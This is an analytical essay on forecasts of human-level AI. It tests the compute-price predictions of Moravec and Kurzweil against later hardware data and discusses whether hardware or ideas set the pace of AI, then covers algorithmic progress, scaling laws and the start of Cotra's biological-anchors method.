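Kurzweil forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test, by conversing like a person, in 2029. He projected that $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computation in about 2023, and he expected the study of the brain to supply the software by the end of that decade. AI Impacts point out that he never measured progress on the software in years, so the six-year gap is a judgement and doesn't come from the price curve.

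His route to 2045, as AI Impacts reconstruct it from the book, goes like this:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations per second.
2. The world spends $10^12 a year on computation by then, which is a billion times $1,000, so each year it adds at least 10^26 calculations per second. That equals all living human brains.
3. Kurzweil didn't consider this a singularity, because he thought the change would not yet be profound enough.
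4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26, and a year's new computers are a billion times as powerful as all human brains. He called this the singularity.

AI Impacts couldn't see why the threshold should be a billion times human intelligence, or why matching the whole human race in the early 2030s wouldn't already be disruptive. On Kurzweil's curve, a threshold of a million times would bring the date forward by about seven years. The curve also doesn't reach 10^26 calculations per second for $1,000 until 2049, the year his appendix gives, and in 2045 it reaches about a fortieth of that.

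### What $1,000 buys

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates how much computing power the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought in each quarter since 2023. To compare chips that work at different precisions, it counts bit-operations, which are operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number. At the end of 2025 a dollar bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. At that rate, $1,000 bought about 9 × 10^13 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, or twice as many with 8-bit numbers.

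These are peak speeds from the makers' specifications, and the price covers the chip on its card or module but not the rest of the computer. Consumer hardware gives a similar figure. AMD's RX 7600 graphics card, which went on sale in 2023 for $270, has a peak speed of about 2.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers, or about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s per $1,000.

Moravec forecast that $1,000 would buy 10^14 instructions per second before 2030. If one 16-bit operation counts as an instruction, a $1,000 graphics chip could almost do this by the end of 2025. Adjusting for inflation since 1997 raises the budget to roughly $2,000, which was enough to pass the target. Ordinary processors haven't come close. One with sixteen cores, each completing four instructions per cycle at 5 billion cycles a second, manages 3.2 × 10^11, about 300 times too few. The graphics chip is the fairer comparison, because Moravec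 derived his target from simple operations repeated across an image, which such chips do well. But his MIPS ratings came from benchmark programs, while the graphics chip's figure is its peak speed, and real programs often run well below that.

Kurzweil's forecast was far too high. His curve gives 5 × 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2025 and 1.1 × 10^17 in 2026, which are about 600 and 1,300 times what $1,000 bought at 16 bits at the end of 2025. Adjusting for inflation since 2005 would reduce those ratios by about 40%. Even if every bit-operation counted as a full calculation, the 2025 figure would be 36 times too high. He can't explain the gap by appealing to simpler neural-network arithmetic either, because his 2001 essay already assumed it for every year from 2000 and took it to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional calculation.

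| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | 0.66 million MIPS for $1 million in 1986 | About 1,100 MIPS |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 operations/s for $10 million before 2010 | Reached in 2004 for about $6 million |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 instructions/s for $1,000 before 2030 | About 9 × 10^13 at 16 bits, end of 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 calculations/s for $1,000 in about 2023 | About 3.5 × 10^13 at 16 bits |
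| Kurzweil, 2005 | 5 × 10^16 calculations/s for $1,000 in 2025 | About 9 × 10^13 at 16 bits |

Kurzweil's forecast was too high mostly because improvement in price-performance slowed, and less because he had assumed it would accelerate. In 2000 his curve had a doubling time of a little over 14 months. If that pace had held, $1,000 would have bought 4.4 × 10^15 calculations per second in 2025, 50 times the real figure at 16-bit precision. The acceleration in his formula adds another factor of 11.

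Epoch AI put the current doubling time for computation per dollar at 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3. At that rate, $1,000 would buy Kurzweil's 10^16 calculations per second, at 16-bit precision, in about 2037 instead of 2023. The confidence interval gives a range of 2035 to 2042. The 10^26 calculations per second that he expected in the mid-2040s would arrive in about 2094.

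### What slowed, and what took its place

In the mid-2000s manufacturers lost the easiest way of making processors faster, which was to shrink the transistors and lower their voltage in proportion. They had relied on a pattern that the engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues described in 1974. A switching transistor uses power in proportion to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the clock frequency. Halving all its dimensions and its voltage halves C, cuts V² to a quarter and lets f double. The transistor's power and area both fall to a quarter, so each square millimetre of chip gives off the same heat as before while running twice as fast.

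This stopped working when engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors that switch at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. With V fixed, the same shrinkage leaves each transistor using the same power in a quarter of the area, so each square millimetre gives off four times the heat. Designers responded by holding clock speeds down. Desktop processors ran at 3 to 4 billion cycles a second in 2005, and the fastest now run at about 6 billion.

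The cost of a transistor also no longer falls as dependably as it did. Each generation of chips fits more transistors on a silicon wafer, but the wafer costs more because it needs more processing steps and more expensive equipment. Manufacturers keep their costs private, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain from fitting more transistors is cancelled by the higher cost of the wafer.

Chip designers used the extra transistors to do more operations at once. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simple arithmetic units that apply the same instruction to different data, which suits AI because most of the work is multiplying matrices. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and, in 2017, "Tensor Cores" that could each do 64 multiplications and additions per clock cycle (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, *How Much Progress Has There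 Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026).

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that speed doubled every 1.43 years with 16-bit numbers, every 1.67 years with 32-bit numbers, and every 2.05 to 3.79 years with the 64-bit numbers that much scientific work needs. Release prices doubled about every five years, so 16-bit speed per dollar must have doubled roughly every two years. That fits the older series in Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, in which price-performance doubled every 2.1 years for machine-learning GPUs and every 2.5 years for GPUs in general.

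Some of this progress can't be repeated. Halving the bits used for each value roughly doubles the operations a chip can do, and recent Nvidia chips have gone down to 4 bits, so few halvings are left. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise "Huang's law", a popular measure of Nvidia's progress, for comparing 16-bit speeds on old chips with 4-bit speeds on new ones. This makes progress look nearly twice as fast as they found it to be.

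The rate at which a chip can fetch data from its main memory has also lagged, doubling only about every 3.3 years. Over ten years, 16-bit speed rises about 130-fold but the memory rate only about eightfold, so programs that need a lot of data for each calculation speed up much less than advertised.

### Cheaper computation and bigger budgets

The largest AI systems have grown much faster than price-performance, because their owners have also spent more. According to Epoch AI's quarterly figures, spending on the chips it tracks rose from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a factor of 16, while the computing power that a dollar bought rose by a factor of 2.5. Buyers therefore acquired 40 times as much computing power per quarter. Measured in doublings, roughly three-quarters of that increase came from spending.

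Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers did much better than his forecast for $1,000 machines, probably because a government can raise its budget when prices fall too slowly. In 2001 he expected a supercomputer to reach 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by 2010, and IBM's Sequoia had that peak speed in 2012. *High-Performance Statistical Computing (HPSC)* includes a chart in which the fastest supercomputers double in peak speed every 1.5 to 2 years, but the chart doesn't include their cost, so it can't be used to measure how fast computation got cheaper.

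Moravec didn't foresee how much companies would spend on computers for AI. When a reader suggested that a $20 million computer with human-level intelligence would be worth the money, he replied that nobody saw enough need for one or found the idea plausible enough. By the end of 2025, AI companies were spending $20 million on chips about every 45 minutes.

Spending can't keep growing at this rate for long. Another sixteenfold rise would take annual spending on these chips from $240 billion to nearly $4 trillion, and a second would take it to about half of the world's present economic output. Gains in price-performance don't face this limit, so forecasts that run for decades depend on them much more than the recent growth of AI systems has.

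The economist John Quiggin, in *Singularity draft review* (2005), explained that total spending on computation rises as it gets cheaper if a 1% fall in price makes people buy more than 1% more of it. He thought at the time that the response was only slightly larger than that. A response of that size is far too small to explain a sixteenfold rise in spending alongside a 2.5-fold gain in price-performance. Buyers must also have wanted far more computation at any given price, presumably because of what AI could now do with it.

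### Do exponentials become S-curves?

In his review of Kurzweil's book, Quiggin objected that no exponential trend can continue indefinitely. He noted that the industry's plans covered only two or three more generations of chips, enough for perhaps a hundredfold increase in computing power, and that on current trends transistors would be smaller than atoms within about 15 years.

On this view, progress follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) names the logistic and Gompertz curves as the ones forecasters use most. In the logistic curve, the growth rate is proportional to 1 − y/L, where y is the present level and L the ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth is only a tenth slower than it was at the start, a difference that noisy price data would easily hide. People therefore can't tell from a century of data whether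 the ceiling is five doublings away or fifty.

Kurzweil accepted that each technology follows an S-curve, and he expected Moore's law itself to end by 2019. But he argued that a new technology takes over when progress in the old one levels off, as had already happened four times in computing, and that the successive S-curves together produce continuing exponential growth. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next and thought carbon nanotubes were a promising way to build them.

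Moravec gave a similar answer and cited false alarms. In the mid-1970s engineers warned that chips with details 3 micrometres across were close to the limit, and new warnings followed in 1996 about details of 0.1 micrometres. He thought solutions usually already existed in laboratories, and that companies paid to develop them once they had to.

Readers of Quiggin's review disagreed about who bore the burden of proof. Tyler Emerson thought that anyone predicting a slowdown after 100 years of exponential growth needed extraordinary evidence. Another commenter replied that if Emerson accepted there was a limit somewhere, the past century gave him no reason to put it more than 30 years away. Emerson then cited the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform about 10^50 operations per second. The calculation shows that physics allows further progress,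 but it doesn't help predict the date, which depends on whether engineers find an affordable next step in time.

Studies of other technologies give some support to each side. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) finds that short stretches of a noisy exponential can look like S-curves, but that the flattening doesn't last. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), also found that long-run cost trends are fairly consistent, though occasional breaks change them.

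Computing since 2005 looks like one of those breaks. Clock speeds followed an S-curve, but price-performance kept improving. In Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 is 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, a gain that took less than half of the period since 2005. So Kurzweil was right that computation would keep getting cheaper, but the doubling time for price-performance lengthened when his law required it to shrink.

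Kurzweil was also wrong about why the trend would continue. Neither nanotubes nor the quantum-interference devices that Moravec expected have replaced the silicon transistor. Manufacturers now stack memory chips in layers, but processors still use integrated circuits, Kurzweil's fifth technology, in a more parallel and specialised arrangement. His theory requires a new technology with plenty of room to improve. Specialisation offers less room for improvement, because a chip that already uses most of its area to multiply 4-bit numbers can't become much more specialised.

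## Whether hardware or ideas set the pace of AI

To get from cheap hardware to a date for human-level AI, a forecaster has to believe that the software will be ready at about the same time. People who believe this may have any of three claims in mind:

- Fast hardware is *necessary*, so human-level AI can't arrive before it.
- Fast hardware is *sufficient*, so the programs follow without much trouble once it exists.
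- Hardware *sets the pace*. Researchers need ideas as well, but they find good ones about as fast as they get better computers.

Necessity gives only an earliest date, so a forecast based on prices has to rely on sufficiency or on pace.

### Turing's billion binary digits

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) asked what a machine would need to do well at his imitation game, now usually called the Turing test. He concluded that the problem was "mainly one of programming" rather than hardware.

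Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. Turing favored the low end, and said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 to play the imitation game well, at least against a blind man. He estimated that 10^9 digits was half the capacity of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and that the techniques of 1950 could already provide 10^7. He thought the machines probably didn't need to get faster, because their parts worked about a thousand times as fast as nerve cells.

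Programming looked much harder. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he calculated that sixty people could finish the job in fifty years if they discarded nothing. Working every day, they would write about 1.1 billion digits. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain contains so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program. An experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that might fix it.

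In 1950, Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with about 10^9 binary digits of storage would play the imitation game well. Many desktop computers in 2000 had 128 megabytes of memory, which is just over that amount, and they were vastly faster than any machine Turing had used. But no program of that time could play the game to the standard he predicted. Either the hardware wasn't enough without better ideas, or he had underestimated how much hardware was needed.

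In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute Turing tests in which people talked to a human and a machine at once. When the language model Llama 3.1 405B was told to adopt a persona, people picked it as the human 56% of the time. The model consists of 405 billion numbers, or about 6.5 × 10^12 binary digits at 16 bits each, which is 6,500 times the 10^9 that Turing thought would be enough. It also performs about 8 × 10^11 operations for each word or part of a word it produces. A computer of 1950, at around a thousand operations a second, would have needed about 25 years for each one. A better design might need far fewer operations, but Turing's view that computers probably didn't need to be faster looks mistaken.

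### Would anything fly with enough power?

In his 1976 essay, Moravec argued that intelligence can't be very hard to build, because evolution produced it more than once. The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates was something like a hydra, with a primitive nerve net. Yet an octopus in a Cousteau film, after many failed attempts, pulled the cork out of a fishbowl to get at the lobster inside.

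Moravec then compared AI to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible long before people managed it. Early designers such as Samuel Langley, who built steam-powered aircraft, struggled because their engines produced too little power for their weight. Moravec concluded, "With enough power anything will fly". He thought people could refine a wing most effectively once they had bad aeroplanes to learn from.

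He claimed that AI researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most of their problems but had no machines that could run them, so they spent their time looking for methods that needed less computation, sometimes with no evidence that any existed. Faster machines, he argued, would let them compare rival schemes by experiment. He blamed the field's neglect of this partly on fear for its funding and partly on "scientific snobbery" among people who wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics. He wondered where space travel would be if Goddard and von Braun had first looked for the universal laws of rocket construction.

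John McCarthy, who ran the Stanford laboratory where Moravec was a student, responded within three weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). (The comments are unsigned, but the file comes from his directory on the laboratory's computer.) He saw no guarantee that the current ideas in AI would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the present processing power, a thousand times what Moravec wanted. He also thought that existing computers could achieve it if somebody programmed them well enough. He called the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false", but granted that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

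McCarthy therefore held that hardware was not sufficient and that more of it was not strictly necessary, but he left open the possibility that it might set the pace.

He also proposed a test of whether brute force could solve vision. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 would take 160,000 seconds, or less than two days, to put a million-point image through all the processing of the visual system. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and a newer machine, the KL-10, could do the job in about nine hours. If a brute-force solution existed, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate it on a single picture.

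McCarthy's test is a good objection to the claim that computing power is sufficient, because people who already know what program to run can run it on a slow computer and wait. It works less well against the claim that hardware sets the pace of AI. Someone who has to find the program by trial and error might want to test a thousand variants, and at 44 hours each, testing them on a single picture would take five years. The test therefore refutes Moravec's claim that researchers already had the solutions, but not his argument that they need computing power for their experiments.

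### Thirty years at one MIPS

In 1998, Moravec tried to explain why AI had made disappointing progress even though the power of computers in general had grown 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990. He argued that AI programs had received almost none of the increase. Budgets shrank and the number of researchers grew, so the field used falling prices to buy cheaper computers instead of faster ones.

| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Cost | Speed |
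|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | Comparable to a 1998 supercomputer | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | About $500,000 when new | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

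After 1990 there were no cheaper computers worth buying, and the power available to individual programs doubled every year, reaching 500 million instructions per second (MIPS) by 1998. During those years, programs began to transcribe speech and robots drove across the country. In 1996 a program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS, so the same run at 1 MIPS would have taken nearly five years.

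Chess was the main public exception to the freeze, because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. Moravec (1978) had noted in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that a Northwestern University program won the Minnesota Open in 1977 on a computer about 20 times as fast as those earlier chess programs had used.

Moravec also gave a reason why more computing power should lead to better programs. At 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. This mechanism is plausible, but learning from examples requires data as well as processing power. The speech program Sphinx II, for instance, learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers.

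### Hanson's two objections

Robin Hanson asked whether AI progress depends on the median researcher's computer or on the best one that anyone in the field has. If it depends on the median, a government could speed up progress by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depends on the best computer, Moravec needed to show that this had also stayed at 1 MIPS, but Hanson thought some researchers had used much more powerful Connection Machines before 1990.

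Moravec replied that several laboratories did get Connection Machines but hardly used them. He had tried half a dozen ways of running his robot program on one with 4,096 processors, and never got more than about 40 MIPS because the processors communicated so slowly. His desktop computer ran at 20 MIPS. He thought the political fallout from firing people would cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that, by Moravec's logic, progress would still speed up after such a cut.

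Moravec then built a small model. A thousand researchers each cost $100,000 a year and each have a 100-MIPS computer that also costs $100,000 a year. Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, a million times more, and the price of computing halves every year, so the hardware is ready in about year 20. Keeping only ten researchers and sharing the computer budget among them gives each one 100 times as much power, which brings the date forward to year 14. (Spending the saved salaries on computers too would gain about another year.)

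But those ten people would have to make all the discoveries a thousand people were going to make in twenty years, and Moravec didn't believe they could. He wrote that discoveries depend partly on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". He still considered computing power "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the time, but accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got enormous machines.

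This is a large concession, because hardware fixes the date in the model only if the researchers finish their work by then, and the model doesn't specify how long that work takes. Hanson asked for a function that gave the rate of successful trials for a given number of researchers and a given amount of computing power. Without one, the argument might even be a reason to halt research. He noted that if extra researchers never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to wait and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

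Hanson also objected to the choice of examples. Chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition had improved along with computer speed, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed limited by speed. These researchers had chosen problems that seemed limited by the amount of knowledge in a program, and there was no particular reason to expect faster processors to help with those.

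Moravec answered that these researchers had made a "giant mistake" by focusing on the conscious surface of thought. He believed that most intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. His answer didn't explain where the knowledge would come from. When Hanson pressed him, Moravec said that bigger systems would need far more experimentation and data gathering, and that he hoped a commercial robot industry would pay for it.

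Language models have since weakened this objection, though commercial robots contributed little. The models acquired much of their knowledge of the world by training on enormous amounts of text. Translation and everyday reasoning had looked like problems of knowledge, but they improved greatly with more computing power once researchers had the text and a method for extracting knowledge from it. Hanson was therefore right that speed alone wouldn't have been enough.

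### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in a 2011 article, "The Singularity Isn't Near", that ideas are the bottleneck in AI. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely by 2045, because scientific progress is irregular and shows no sign of accelerating exponentially.

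They also expected a "complexity brake". In the passage that Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they write that the more deeply one studies a natural system, the more specialised knowledge and complicated theories one usually needs. They expected this to be especially true of the brain, since evolution has shaped each of its structures for a particular job, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors. Like Moravec, they used birds as an analogy, which appears in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy wouldn't be enough to simulate its flight, because one would also need to know how the parts work together.

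Kurzweil accepted that hardware alone was not sufficient. In a talk on the website Edge, *The Singularity*, he said that a machine with enough power but no software would be just "an extremely fast calculator". He disagreed with Allen and Greaves about how quickly people would learn to write the software. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), he argued that the brain's design must be simpler than they supposed. The human genome compresses to only about 50 million bytes, far too little to specify every connection separately, so he reasoned that much of the brain must consist of repeated patterns.

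This shows that the brain's initial design has a short description, but not how long people will take to find or understand it. A short program can be extremely hard to work out from its behaviour.

His other evidence came from the mathematician Martin Grötschel, who had studied a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute, roughly 43 million times faster. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000. Hardware speed doubled every 18 months, and algorithm speed every 12. But mathematicians had studied this well-defined type of problem for decades, and it isn't obvious that progress in AI would follow the same pattern.

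AI Impacts thought Allen and Greaves hadn't given enough evidence to settle the matter. Slow progress and a long way to go don't by themselves rule out arrival by a particular date. Judging the claim would take comparable measurements of progress in brain science and AI.

Since then AI has advanced a great deal without a detailed theory of the brain. The complexity brake may well have slowed neuroscience, but it applies to AI only if programmers have to understand what they are building, and the most successful methods work without much of that understanding.

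### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, gave the best-known argument for general methods that use computation. He concluded from seventy years of AI research that these methods are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. Researchers usually plan as though their computing power will stay the same, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But far more computing power becomes available soon after a typical project ends, and programs that can use it then overtake those built on expert knowledge.

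Chess was one of Sutton's examples. Most computer chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, and he recalled that they "were not good losers" when a program using deep search on special hardware defeated Kasparov.

Ideas still matter in Sutton's view. The reading notes *The bitter lesson of AI research* quote him telling researchers to build in "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity", and somebody has to invent those methods. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, as support for him. In that study, general techniques for stabilising learning, which are themselves ideas of the kind Sutton recommends, did better than improvements specific to reinforcement learning.

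A later chess result also supports McCarthy. In 2009 the program Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament against human players in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, one ten-thousandth as many as Deep Blue. At Moravec's rate of 16,000 instructions per position, that is about 320 MIPS, slightly slower than the 1997 personal computer in his table. Ten games are too few for a precise comparison with Kasparov, but an ordinary computer of 1997 could probably have played at or near the level of Deep Blue if anyone had known how to write the program.

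Nobody knew, and programmers learned largely by building strong chess programs on faster machines and then improving them. This fits Moravec's account of flight, in which power comes first and refinement follows. It also means that doing something for the first time can take thousands of times more computing power than doing it later.

### Measuring progress in algorithms

The comparison AI Impacts asked for is now partly possible, at least for AI. Researchers choose a level of performance and measure how much training compute successive methods need to reach it. If a newer method needs half as much, better algorithms have contributed as much as a doubling of computing power.

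Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI tracked how much computation image recognition required as algorithms improved in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Matching the performance of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019, so the amount needed had halved about every 16 months.

Language models are harder to compare because few developers train new models to match old ones exactly. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model to more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023. They assumed that error falls in a regular way as developers use more computation and data, and attributed the remaining improvement over time to better algorithms. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months,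 with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Growth in computing power still contributed more to the overall improvement than algorithms did.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where these gains came from. They started from an estimate of a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, then removed important innovations from small models one at a time to see how much computing each had saved. Together, the innovations they tested accounted for a factor of less than 10. From other published work, they estimated that the innovations they hadn't tested added less than another factor of 10, which put the total under 100.

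Most of the missing gain seems to come from improvements whose benefit grows with scale. Suppose the error of an old method falls in proportion to C^−a, where C is training compute, and that of a new method in proportion to C^−b, with b larger than a. To match the new method's error at compute C, the old method needs more compute by a factor proportional to C^(b/a − 1). If b is a quarter larger than a, this factor becomes 1.8 times as large with every tenfold increase in C. A method that saves a factor of 2 in a small experiment would then save a factor of about 60 in a training run a million times as large.

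Gundlach and colleagues found this sort of difference between LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, and transformers, which handle many words in parallel and underlie today's language models. When they allowed for scale, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the change from LSTMs to transformers. They reached this figure by extrapolating to training runs much larger than their own, so it is less certain than the small-scale measurements.

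For 2012 to 2023, their work gives an average gain of about 2.2 times a year at the largest scales (a halving time of about 10 months) and at most 1.5 times a year for small models (at least 20 months). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the current rate was about 4 times a year (6 months). These 2025 estimates differ partly because they describe different periods and sizes of model, so asking for a single rate of algorithmic progress may be a mistake.

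The dominance of one change also fits a warning from Leiserson and colleagues (2020), who studied how computing might keep improving as miniaturisation slows. They expected gains from software and algorithms to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns as people explore each type of computation further.

### What a price curve can still tell a forecaster

The claim that hardware is sufficient is wrong. By the end of 2005 the fastest supercomputer, IBM's Blue Gene/L, could perform more than 2 × 10^14 operations a second, over twice Moravec's estimate for the brain. AI researchers didn't have access to it, but even if they had, they wouldn't have known what to run on it, since the transformer didn't appear until 2017.

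It is harder to judge whether AI needs a lot of computing power. Some minimum must exist, but nobody knows what it is, and Pocket Fritz shows that it can be far below what the first successful program uses. McCarthy's belief that the computers of 1976 were powerful enough is still unproven. The evidence does suggest that researchers have needed a lot of computing power to *find* programs that work.

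Moravec's claim about pace therefore holds only in a qualified form. Once researchers have a method that keeps improving with computation, their progress depends heavily on how much computation they can use. Hardware also affects which ideas look worth pursuing, since an improvement that grows with scale may seem unimpressive in a small experiment. But researchers must first find such a method, and nobody has a curve that predicts when they will find the next one.

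Even this version doesn't support a forecast from prices alone. In Moravec's own history, computation became far cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but the amount available to AI programs hardly changed. A forecaster therefore has to track how much computing power researchers actually use, and allow for better algorithms. If price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, a fixed budget closes a hundredfold shortage of computing power in about 11 years. If algorithms also become 2.2 times as efficient each year, the wait falls to about four years, and at 4 times a year it falls to about two and a half. These rates describe how quickly the cost of repeating an existing result falls, so they apply only if researchers lack computing power rather than an idea.

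## Forecasts based on the computing power used in training

Moravec and Kurzweil asked how many operations per second it takes to *run* a mind, but since about 2020 forecasters have more often asked how many total operations it takes to *produce* one. They changed the question because developers create today's language models by training them, which takes far more computation than generating any single answer. Training repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until the network predicts text well.

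For most language models, the total depends on two numbers: N, the number of parameters, and D, the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N more. Training therefore takes about

C = 6ND

operations. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. With that much computation, the finished model could process 900 billion tokens. A person talking without a pause would need around ten thousand years to get through as many words.

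Developers can also spread a total over time, so with half as many chips the same training run just takes twice as long.

### Scaling laws

To forecast from training compute, one has to know what more of it buys. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. (More exactly, it is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next.) When they chose the model size well for each budget, the loss followed a power law:

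L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

The constant C₀ depends on details such as how one splits text into tokens. They found similar laws for parameters, with an exponent of 0.076, and for data, with an exponent of 0.095. The network's shape, such as whether it was deep or wide, hardly mattered.

With an exponent of 0.050, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times the compute. But the law held over many orders of magnitude, so a developer could estimate the return on a much bigger training run before paying for it.

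Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, treated parameters and data together:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict what people will write. The second term is the penalty for too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little data. The researchers trained over 400 models to find out how to divide a fixed computing budget between parameters and data. In one experiment, they set nine budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, tried many model sizes at each, and looked for the one with the lowest loss.

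Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase parameters and data about equally, using roughly three times as much of each when the computing budget grows tenfold. For the same increase, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the data. Kaplan's team had trained all their models on one schedule, which made the adjustments to the model smaller towards the end of a long run. Models measured partway through therefore looked worse than they would have on a schedule designed for a shorter run, which distorted the comparison.

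Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with four times the parameters and about a fifth of the training data. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a large collection of exam questions, over seven percentage points more than Gopher.

The formula couldn't have predicted that score, because it predicts only loss. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a valuable new ability may barely change it. A model that learns to multiply large numbers, for instance, gets better at predicting only a tiny share of ordinary writing.

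The formula also predicts loss less reliably than its fit to past results suggests. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) confirms that it describes the original experiments well, but finds that its predictions get worse the further a run is from those used to fit it. Researchers also don't agree on why loss follows a power law. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), a popular suggestion is that this comes from power laws in the data, such as Zipf's law, which says that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. Without an accepted explanation, it's hard to say where the trend would end.

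Forecasters can therefore use a scaling law to predict how fast the loss will fall, but not how low it must get before a model can do what people do. The best-known forecast of this kind addressed this problem by returning to comparisons with the human brain.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report written at Open Philanthropy, estimated when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her formula for the computation needed with the methods of 2020 is

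training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second. For text, that amount is three or four words. Cotra centred F on 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for less sophisticated designs.

P is the number of parameters. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time they process an input. She thought between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second would be enough. This gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 parameters, and she centred her estimate on 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain. KP^α is the number of training examples for a model with P parameters.

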